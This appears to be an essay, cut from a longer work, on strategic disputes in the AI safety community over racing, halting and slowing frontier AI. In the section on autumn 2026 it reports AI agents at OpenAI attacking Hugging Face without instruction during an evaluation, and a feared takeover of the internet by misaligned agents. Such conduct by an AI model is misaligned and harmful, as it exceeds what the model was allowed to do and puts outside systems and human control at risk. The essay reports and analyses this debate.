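Before Tegmark distinguished the two camps, Ngo had argued that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that its strategies tend to increase its own power whatever its members' motives. Such a strategy provokes resistance, though it isn't necessarily a mistake, and he wanted the community to consider more cooperative ones. His criticism applies to both camps. A company that builds superintelligence first would have enormous power, and most proposals for regulating AI would let people in the safety community decide which models to allow. Ngo noted that MIRI supports some of the strongest of these proposals.

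Habryka objected to treating the community as one power base. He has tried to build neutral institutions that inform other people, because he expects plans that begin with him and his friends becoming powerful to end in a fight with everyone else who wants power. He said parts of the community are in active conflict, and that he had tried to get effective altruism to shut down or disappear. Ngo compared him to an Episcopalian who admits sharing friends, motives and many policies with the Baptists but denies sharing a power base with them. Outsiders don't see these quarrels, only people who go to the same events and support many of the same laws.

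Ngo suggested judging how united the groups are by how fiercely they fight and how many policies they share. He also accepted that Habryka's organisation seeks power less than most. One reader said the exchange had made them less likely to group that organisation with the others. For the dispute about superintelligence, whether outsiders would trust the people enforcing a halt matters more than whether the groups form one power base or five. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard might still oppose a halt because they expect a body powerful enough to enforce one to abuse that power.

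### Alignment in a race

Amodei makes the best-known case for building superintelligence carefully, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that how large the risk is depends on how developers train, inspect and restrain their models, and that the right choices can make it very small. A commenter who leans towards Camp A adds that we will have more than one attempt, because researchers can learn from systems that fall just short of superintelligence.

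In a comment on *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, someone who mainly works towards international coordination listed the points that still don't convince well-informed optimists. Some think corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off, isn't so hard to train. They argue that Claude seems to understand the idea fairly well, and that developers could stop before they reach a level of ability where corrigibility breaks down. Others don't expect an AI to improve itself so suddenly that the next training run could be the last. The commenter knew the opposing arguments but wasn't more than 75% confident in the pessimistic answer on any of these points.

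Pessimists reply that success with today's models is weak evidence about much more capable ones. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calls Amodei's view the "operational excellence" theory of alignment. He agrees that safeguards mostly work for current systems and that careless developers could make things worse, but he thinks Amodei merely asserts that diligence will be enough for superintelligence. In an earlier essay, Amodei said that pessimists rely on a hidden assumption about how single-minded an AI would be. A commenter on *On the Adolescence of Technology* objects that pessimists have argued carefully for this claim rather than assuming it.

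In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the forecasting group AI Futures Project frames the disagreement as one about how many years of slowdown are needed. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, even if AI helps with the safety research. He says America's lead over China is far shorter than that, so a deal with China is probably necessary. Lifland reads Amodei as thinking that a slowdown within the United States could be enough. How many years are needed is a much better question for them to investigate than whether alignment is "hard", because both could call it hard while one expects it to take two years and the other twenty.

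### Whether a halt could hold

The first argument against relying on a halt is that democracies might lose their lead over China if they stopped alone. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI, and says they have a substantial lead in computing power, the most important ingredient. Tegmark's Camp A commenter complained that Yudkowsky's calls for a ban left others to work out a treaty much wider than any existing one, while Russia was fighting a war in Europe and relations with China were poor. The commenter would have taken the idea more seriously if it had started from something like the New START treaty on nuclear weapons or the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme.

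Even a successful halt might go badly. The doubts listed under *Plan 1 and Plan 2* include worries that a pause becomes less stable the longer it lasts, and that enforcing one would create a huge bureaucracy that stifles innovation and makes it harder to do anything sensible with AI. Governments may also be too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a day to say hello to another tree.

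Not all supporters of a halt think it must start with a treaty. One commenter noted that in 1975 biologists observed a moratorium on some kinds of genetic engineering without a law requiring it, and that spacefaring countries follow shared guidelines to avoid contaminating other planets. These examples show that a strong consensus can restrain scientists. But contaminating Mars offered no large profit or military advantage, while building advanced AI could offer both, and the commenter accepted that consensus might not be enough for AI.

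Lifland proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating. If talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing, and try to slow China down as well. This answers part of the objection because the pause doesn't depend on China agreeing, though the United States would still have to tell in time whether China is negotiating in good faith.

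### Frank warnings

Both sides also need influence, and they disagree about how people gain it. In January 2026, Amodei warned against "doomerism", which he described as quasi-religious thinking about AI risk. He thought sensational voices had demanded extreme action without enough evidence and provoked a backlash. On this view, people lose credibility if they give warnings that the evidence doesn't yet support, and they may have little left when the evidence arrives. The style of a message also affects its influence. The day after signing the 2025 statement, one person received an email about taking the future back from Big Tech, and thought it might put off undecided people who work at large technology companies.

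In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz replies that Amodei was blaming the backlash on the people who had spoken most plainly. He reads Amodei's essay as advice to take the risk seriously but not to say so too bluntly or call for anything too costly. A commenter on *Plan 1 and Plan 2* favored frankness for a more practical reason, which is that many people stay quiet because they don't want to look strange in front of friends and important people. The commenter hoped that Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would make it feel reasonable to tell those people that AI might kill everyone.

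Some evidence that frankness works comes from September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned about the danger. The newsletter writer Alberto says in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that this made safety concerns mainstream and made people more receptive to Amodei's call to slow down a few days later. But a series of hacks by AI agents had also alarmed people that summer, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect was due to Coxon. Researchers could ask officials which warnings they remember, whether those warnings made them trust the speaker more or less, and what they did next. People who think frankness wastes influence should say how many officials would have to report the opposite to change their minds.

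### Cover for racing

One of Tegmark's commenters suggested dividing people by whether they think alignment research is worth doing even though it may give companies cover to race. The worry is that a politician who sees hundreds of experts working on technical safety, and few calling for a halt, may conclude that the experts think the risk is manageable. A commenter on *Plan 1 and Plan 2* imagined people who want to race pointing at these researchers and asking why they weren't demanding a pause if the danger was so great.

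A researcher can reduce this effect by signing the superintelligence statement or donating to people trying to stop the race. Carlsmith, who supports capability restraint, relies on saying publicly what he does and doesn't endorse about his employer. Such statements may not reach many of the people who see only the number of safety staff.

Amodei defends Anthropic by arguing that it improves other companies too. When a candidate joins because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people do this. He calls this a "race to the top". He admits that it works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off, because Anthropic's example also encourages others to race to superintelligence,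 and the company could set a good example while in second place.

Evidence could settle part of this dispute. A researcher could search records of legislative hearings and company lobbying for cases where someone cited safety teams as a reason not to regulate, and compare them with cases where evidence from the same teams led to a stricter rule. Someone whose crux is whether safety teams give companies cover against regulation would need to say in advance what balance between the two kinds of cases would make them leave.

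### What would change their minds

Amodei has publicly stated a crux. He gives three reasons for thinking a pause is undesirable: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever lost the third belief, whatever happened to the other two.

Whether a halt is feasible isn't a crux for him, because he calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable. Ben, likewise, would still worry about the poison if Ana proved there were no crocodiles. Proof that China would honour a treaty would answer the first objection but only weaken the second, by removing the concern that China would build AI first. He would still have the benefits of AI to weigh, and his belief that careful building can work.

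Amodei's stated crux is also very vague, because "possible to build AI safely" could mean possible next year in a race or possible eventually with unlimited time. Lifland could accept the second. Someone could put Lifland's number to Amodei and ask what Anthropic should do if building safely took ten years and its lead over China were only two. Amodei would then have to choose between his fear of authoritarian states and his promise to stop, and he hasn't said which he would put first.

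China's intentions are a crux for Lifland, but only for the later part of his plan. He would pause first regardless, because he sees the pause as a way to bring about negotiations, and would resume development if he became convinced that China would race no matter what. Evidence that alignment needed only a year or two of extra work would weaken his case for the plan more, since it would undercut his main reason for thinking a deal with China is necessary.

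A newer division doesn't fit Tegmark's camps. The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes what he calls "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA), the view that safety-minded companies, employees and countries should stop whether or not anyone else does. *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, by Mowshowitz, summarises Alexander's argument as an Ideological Turing Test, an attempt to state a view as its holder would. In this summary, Alexander thinks a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, so much of humanity's hope lies in having careful people at the companies if it doesn't. He thinks persuading those people to leave would slightly help the effort to get a pause but badly damage this fallback plan.

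Two good candidates for Alexander's cruxes are therefore how likely a global pause is and how much insiders could achieve without one. If he thought alignment was almost certain to fail in a race, he would have much less reason to want them to stay. Someone who thinks it is wrong in itself to help build something that might kill everyone doesn't need either forecast to decide. Mowshowitz, who disagrees with Alexander, starts close to that position, since he says anyone who keeps building such a thing needs a very good reason. Evidence that insiders achieve a lot could be such a reason, so it might still change his mind.

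The clearest reported change of mind came from an anonymous commenter on *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* who used to believe in building superintelligence before someone evil did, but gave this up on realising how hard alignment was. This is the kind of change one would look for when testing for a crux. However, the commenter still tries to find ways for Camp A to succeed, because they think Camp B will probably fail. The change therefore affected the commenter's hopes more than their work.

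### The autumn of 2026

In July 2026, during a security evaluation, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being instructed to. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic said on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These pauses show that a leading company can stop part of its work while competitors continue. But they were short responses to failures of control, and someone in Camp A would support them too, so they are little evidence of whether anyone could sustain a halt for years.

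In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He argued that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that the attack on Hugging Face showed how a group of misaligned agents might behave. He feared that a similar group could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside every frontier company, coordinating the pace of development among democracies, and then seeking agreement with authoritarian governments.

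This was a change from January, when Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing AI untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on if democratic ones agreed to slow down. By September he thought a slowdown could preserve America's lead, though his view on stopping had not changed. He also said a pause had made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models were then too weak to show the problems researchers needed to study, whereas he called current ones a "gold mine". Whether extra time would be useful looks like a crux for him on slowing down, though he set it out only after changing his mind.

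Other company heads quickly agreed, but they supported different measures. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Altman also promised to accept outside evaluators, and saw no need to wait for new laws or an exemption from competition law. Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported independent auditors, but wanted the benefits of AI to spread and no small group to control it. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding them back would not remove the danger if it comes from AI systems improving AI inside a company.

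The governments were less enthusiastic. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to exclude China. Later in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. This makes a deal on AI safety look slightly more feasible than it did that summer, but the channel doesn't require either country to give anything up.

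By 25 September, OpenAI had announced a wider pause that covered training of its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would end the pause only when it was confident in additional safeguards. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* describes the accord as voluntary and says it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord fits Tegmark's description of Camp A, which he expected to prefer voluntary commitments to binding safety standards.

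Amodei, who heads a leading AI company, now wants binding rules. In the second essay, published on 30 November, he asked for laws that would require risk assessments, independent testing and outside evaluators, allow the government to block dangerous models, and limit how fast AI can improve itself. He still opposes a halt, so the choice between voluntary and binding rules no longer separates the camps.

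The community's critics welcomed much of this but didn't change their positions. Lifland supported the assessments, testing and evaluators, but still wants a pause as soon as possible. Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei that a federal law shouldn't stop states from going further, but still considers Anthropic's best practice "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. Neither man's view of a halt had depended on whether company leaders would endorse slowing down, so the leaders' endorsement gave them no reason to change it.

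Amodei's most specific proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable new model to help build the next one. If this started in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, the median projection by Lifland's group is that it would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, which would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four if it continued throughout. Anthropic also postponed the main training run of a new model by six weeks, which in the same projection delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. These projections are very uncertain, and Amodei would let a regulator lengthen the waiting period substantially.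 But Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years, and the initial waiting period would provide that much time only if his estimates were too low by a factor of ten or more.

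## How separating disputes helps debate, and what prevents it

People who argue about several questions at once often present evidence about a belief that the other person's view doesn't depend on. For example, Adam Scholl responded on LessWrong to early demonstrations of automated alignment, in which AI systems do alignment research. He said he struggles to imagine this approach working, but that the demonstrations weren't a crux for him. He guessed that his cruxes were how promising today's methods are in general and whether an AI's abilities might suddenly outgrow whatever had kept it aligned. He thought the demonstrations would seem like stronger evidence to people who already expected larger versions to help.

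Bundling can also hide agreement. In 2025 the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, criticised Yudkowsky and Soares's book in a short review. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, thought MacAskill believed that alignment was going well and that the leading companies were sensible. Shlegeris told him that, as far as he knew, MacAskill put the chance of an AI takeover at about 5%, considered that far too high a risk, and thought the companies were reckless.

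Bensinger then listed what he and MacAskill seemed to agree on, including that a slowdown would be good in principle and that governments should monitor computing power. He said these points mattered overwhelmingly more to MIRI than the exact size of the risk. MacAskill had called the risk of takeover "enormously important", but Bensinger had thought this might be a polite way to describe a one-in-10,000 chance. MacAskill had not confirmed any of these views.

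People also assume from one opinion that someone belongs to a camp, which is why some of Tegmark's readers didn't want him to name camps. In April 2026 Scott Alexander complained that MIRI and "a few other PauseAI people" were sabotaging every strategy except their own. Replying to a related criticism, a full-time PauseAI volunteer said that the movement has many chapters and a mix of opinions. The volunteer also said they personally favoured a portfolio of different strategies, as Alexander did.

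### What separation makes possible

Once the disputes are separate, people can choose which question to research first. Farah's grid shows that two of her conclusions depend on whether AI companies keep costly safety measures and none depend on when transformative AI will arrive, so her friend should collect evidence about the companies.

They can also bet. Suppose Carla thinks there is an 80% chance that the fellowship adds at least ten people to the field, and Dev thinks there is a 20% chance. If they bet $1,000 at even odds, each expects to gain $600. The loser also has a reason to notice that they were wrong.

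People who continue to disagree can still agree on how to divide resources. If one donor is about to give $1 million to a campaign for a halt and another is about to give $1 million to an equally effective campaign against it, the gifts would cancel out. If each thinks a dollar spent on monitoring computing power does 60% as much good as a dollar spent on an unopposed campaign for their own side, both would do better to fund the monitoring. They could do this without agreeing about a halt, though each would have to trust the other to keep the agreement.

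Someone in the discussion of MacAskill's review wrote that the option to slow AI down would be extremely valuable. Bensinger answered that if everyone agreed about this, he felt silly arguing about other things, and they should first discuss how to get that option.

### How well opponents know each other's views

Most research on how people misjudge their opponents comes from American party politics. For *The Perception Gap* (2019), the nonprofit More in Common surveyed about 2,100 Americans just after the 2018 midterm elections. On average, Democrats and Republicans guessed that about 55% of the other side held certain extreme views, when the true figure was about 30%. Education didn't make people more accurate, and Democrats with a postgraduate degree were about three times as inaccurate as those who hadn't finished high school, perhaps because they had fewer Republican friends.

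The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the Ideological Turing Test in 2011. In a full version, people answer the same questions once as themselves and once as an opponent, and readers try to pick out the impostors. The blogger Leah Libresco ran one that year with Christians and atheists. Her participants volunteered for a contest in understanding the other side, so we can't tell from their results how well most people would do.

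Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012), in *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, used a version that is easier to score. They asked 2,212 Americans to answer a questionnaire about moral values, either for themselves or as a typical liberal or conservative would. Participants knew the direction of the differences between the two groups but exaggerated how large those differences were. They exaggerated even how extreme their own side was, and liberals were the least accurate about both groups.

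These findings carry over only partly to AI safety. Voters mostly learn about their opponents from the news, whereas two people in the AI safety community can usually arrange a call. But they may not talk much. Shlegeris suspected that Bensinger had spent less than 40 hours in total discussing these matters with the Open Philanthropy staff he criticised. When people do talk at length, they can learn a lot. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, the two groups could mostly list each other's best arguments after eight weeks, though their forecasts had barely changed.

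### Adversarial collaboration in psychology

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman coined the term "adversarial collaboration" and took part in one of its clearest successes. He had found that happiness stopped rising once people earned about $75,000 a year, while Matthew Killingsworth had found that it kept rising. In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) reanalysed Killingsworth's data on 33,391 working adults and found that happiness levelled off only among roughly the unhappiest fifth. Kahneman's earlier measure distinguished degrees of unhappiness well but happy people from very happy ones poorly, so each had been right about part of the population.

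Agreeing on a test in advance does not always settle a dispute. The Cogitate Consortium (2025) tested two leading theories of consciousness on 256 people, using predictions that supporters of each theory had agreed on beforehand. The results contradicted important predictions of both theories, but both kept their defenders. After the first results came out in 2023, a group of 124 researchers signed a letter calling one of the theories pseudoscience.

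Clark, Costello and colleagues (2022) review the method in *Keep Your Enemies Close* and argue that it will improve behavioural science. They want each side to begin by describing the other's position in terms the other accepts, which amounts to an Ideological Turing Test. Their case rests mostly on argument and examples, since nobody has randomly assigned scientific disputes to this method or to ordinary research. Kahneman thought people hardly ever change their minds about things that matter, but said he and his opponents had ended up on friendlier terms.

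Psychologists who disagree can usually run an experiment and publish the result, whichever side it supports. Carla and Dev could do something similar with the fellowship, but nobody can test experimentally whether a ten-year halt would hold. In disputes like that, a collaboration could be expected to produce at most a clearer statement of the disagreement and perhaps a more civil debate.

### The exchange of April 2026

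Bensinger had said he was only about 55% sure that effective altruism's effect on AI risk was positive. When someone asked what the bad part was, he answered on X by attributing three views to "Dario and a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people", meaning Dario Amodei and people around Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. In his account, they expect vastly superhuman AI soon but refuse to think about dangers that the data don't yet show. They assume, until someone proves otherwise, that alignment is under control and that governments can't coordinate. And they want worried people to play down their concerns to gain influence.

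Alexander replied that this was untrue. He quoted Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, as putting the chance of doom at 50%, and Amodei as giving a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". He also said MIRI had helped start the race by introducing DeepMind to its funders and getting Altman and Musk interested in AI. So the argument now covered what certain people believe, how openly they say it, whether Anthropic has made things better, who started the race, and whether MIRI was undermining its allies.

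Shlegeris thought both posts were badly confused, and addressed Bensinger's three views one at a time. He generally judged Anthropic's leaders and the people who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy around 2022.

| View in Bensinger's post | Anthropic's leaders | Open Philanthropy's former AI staff |
|---|---|---|
| Worry only about risks that the data already show | A reasonable simple version | Not their view |
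| Presume that alignment is manageable and coordination impossible | A somewhat reasonable accusation | Not their view |
| Play down concerns to gain influence | Not very representative | Not his experience of them |

Shlegeris later said the post didn't describe any of these people particularly accurately. He doubted, for instance, that Amodei expects vastly superhuman AI at all. So he was claiming that nobody held the whole set, though he accepted that Anthropic's leaders held something like parts of it.

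Habryka answered that Shlegeris had the wrong people in mind. He thought the post was somewhat unfair but reasonably accurate about Anthropic's leaders and, at his best guess, about what the current heads of Coefficient Giving and the Centre for Effective Altruism believe. Another participant said they automatically took criticism of Open Philanthropy's views on AI to be about people such as Karnofsky, Carlsmith and the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who had all left by then. Much of the disagreement about the post's accuracy was therefore about which people it described.

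Habryka also argued that a summary of someone's views needn't pass an Ideological Turing Test. He thought a better post would have warned readers that it wasn't trying to, but he didn't think such a warning was always necessary. Bensinger said he had deliberately worded the three views to show their flaws, in the hope of waking people up. This is a fair way to write criticism, since people can hold views with absurd implications they have never accepted, and pointing this out may be useful. But it is a bad way to start looking for a crux, because the people described will reject the summary, as they did here, and everyone will then argue about its accuracy instead of about AI.

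The closest anyone came to testing for a crux was in a disagreement about what Cotra had said. Habryka remembered her saying things a few years earlier that resembled the first and third views, but another participant remembered nothing like that. Habryka offered to look for quotations if the point turned out to be a crux. Nobody said what they would conclude if he found them, and the conversation ended there.

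Alexander's quotations also didn't address Bensinger's main concern. Bensinger cared less about whether Amodei had ever said something frightening than about whether an uninformed person would learn how dangerous the situation is from Anthropic's average public statement, weighted by how prominently the company displays it. A researcher could test this by showing ordinary readers a sample of statements weighted this way and asking how much danger they think the company sees. Even the 25% figure was ambiguous. Shlegeris thought Amodei put the chance of catastrophic misalignment below 5%, and Alexander explained that Amodei was also worried about outcomes such as permanent dictatorship.

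The exchange corrected some mistakes, but neither man said what would change his mind about Anthropic. Bensinger apologised for a "needlessly confusing and sloppy" phrase that mixed up current leaders with tendencies he saw across the movement. Alexander withdrew his claim that MIRI had a strategy of undermining effective altruists.

### Employers, funders and private conversations

Some obstacles would have remained even if everyone had written carefully. Habryka, who made the 55% estimate of Anthropic's share of safety talent, thinks few ties make people defer as much as a job does. An employee may not notice this. When Ngo, then at OpenAI, criticised advocacy for a pause, a commenter recalled becoming much more positive about advertising after joining Google, and more cynical again after leaving. An employee who takes the crux test can report only what they believe now, and can't easily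 tell how much of it came from the job.

Employers can also see what their staff write before the public does. Carlsmith showed his post about joining Anthropic to communications staff at Anthropic and Open Philanthropy before he published it. He disclosed this and said that he was speaking only for himself, but readers can't tell whether the post would have been different if he hadn't shown it to them.

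Funders create a similar problem. Habryka believes that Coefficient Giving withdrew money from some groups largely to punish them for communicating in ways that Moskovitz disliked. Shlegeris said this was not a good summary of the funder's actions, though he was sorry it had stopped funding Lightcone. Outsiders can't settle this by looking at the grants. A commenter on *lukeprog's quick takes* said people could once assume, when Open Philanthropy turned down a grant, that most of its staff thought the money would do more good elsewhere. The commenter suggested that people stop saying the organisation "is funding" something, because the phrase no longer carries the same information.

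Many opinions on strategy are never published. *Big Picture AI Safety* began partly because so many existed only in people's heads and lunchtime conversations at AI companies and shared offices. Habryka was only about 75% confident that anyone had written down the remarks he remembered from Cotra, and thought they might be in private documents. Someone whose view rests on conversations like these can name their crux honestly, but others may be unable to check it.

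### Hidden motives and clashing cultures

People sometimes state a view for its effect, but suspecting someone of this can be as harmful as doing it. Bensinger read MacAskill's sentence about takeover as a signal that MacAskill wasn't one of the complete sceptics, and so paid little attention to its literal meaning. Shlegeris advised replying to the literal claim most of the time, even when the speaker's motives seem doubtful, and discussing motives carefully somewhere else. This advice has a drawback when the suspicion is right, because the speaker may not care about the literal claim.

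Ngo has suggested that the argument over a pause is more about culture than substance. Like those calling for a pause, he would like AI development to go more slowly. But he wants the community to resemble early computer hackers, who enjoyed understanding the machines, and fears that campaigning will make it more like the parts of the environmental movement that oppose nuclear power. He gave the example of people who hesitate to pay for ChatGPT. Their subscriptions make almost no difference to OpenAI, so he thinks their concern is what paying would signal to other people.

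One reader replied that the argument works just as well in reverse, since friendly technical researchers might achieve too little in time and draw more people into capabilities work, while campaigners might win laws and enormous sums for safety. The reader thought it would be more useful to argue about particular policies. Another reader came closer to testing for a crux by asking Ngo whether he would still oppose a worldwide ban on AI experiments if it were feasible and lasted until researchers had a safe plan. Someone who objects only to the culture of campaigning should be able to accept such a ban.

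### The case against looking for cruxes

A skilled talker can always produce another crux. Someone who has good reasons to distrust a company but can't express them as a chain of if-then claims will look unreasonable next to an employee who can. The crux test also works only if people hold their views because they think they're true. If someone's salary or standing depends on a view, a critic who refutes their reason for it is treating a conflict of interest as a mistake, and the person may just find a new reason.

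Habryka was angry in April partly because of this. He said that whenever anyone describes hostile behaviour in the community, others reply that everybody is honest and the behaviour never happened. He was so tired of this that he considered leaving the field.

One participant compared the quarrel to a bargaining game in which two players each demand a share of a pie. If the demands add up to 100% or less, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, neither gets anything. An even split and a 35/65 split are both stable, because neither player gains by changing their demand alone. The rules don't determine which split is fair, so each player may sincerely believe that they are cooperating and the other is being greedy. MIRI and Anthropic's supporters could agree on every forecast about AI and still quarrel in this way over money, credit and influence.

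This is a good reason not to rely on cruxes alone. A funder could check whether interests are shaping beliefs by comparing people who have similar information but different employers, or by seeing whether people's views change when they switch employers. It could also accept written or anonymous answers, which would help people who don't think quickly in debates. Separating the disputes is still worthwhile because it shows how much of a disagreement is about facts and how much is about who gets what.

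### What people have tried

Alexander ran adversarial collaboration contests on his blog, Slate Star Codex. One reader concluded from the 2019 contest that such projects take a lot of work to coordinate and that many teams drop out. Another difficulty, raised in a discussion of a similar project on AI risk, was finding a sceptic who knew the arguments well and cared enough to spend weeks on them.

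Conferences need less commitment. The Curve, which first met in Berkeley in November 2024, invites people who disagree about AI to talk to each other. Nobody seems to have measured whether attendees leave with a more accurate understanding of their opponents. The value of a conference also depends on who is invited, and Habryka claims that organisers of the community's summit on existential security left out some people who didn't go along with its communications strategy.

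When people who disagree write something together, others can read the result. In late 2025 the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, published a list of shared views with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think AI will spread slowly, as earlier technologies did. Both sides agreed that alignment was unsolved and that governments should watch for a secret, rapid acceleration in AI research, but they still disagreed about how likely such an acceleration was.

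Shlegeris recommended an easier check: asking an AI model whether a summary is fair before publishing it. The models he used rated Bensinger's account of MacAskill's review as inaccurate, based on the review alone. But the result depends on how the views are worded. In the argument about Cotra, one participant gave ChatGPT Bensinger's hostile descriptions and concluded that it had found no match. Habryka had the descriptions rewritten in neutral language, and the model then found a partial match for the first view and a strong one for the third.

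The private conversation about MacAskill's review worked better than any of these public attempts. Shlegeris asked Bensinger what he thought MacAskill believed, said where he thought Bensinger was wrong, and asked him how he had read one sentence. Bensinger concluded that he should have asked MacAskill about the apparent tensions in the review instead of publishing his best guess at what MacAskill meant.
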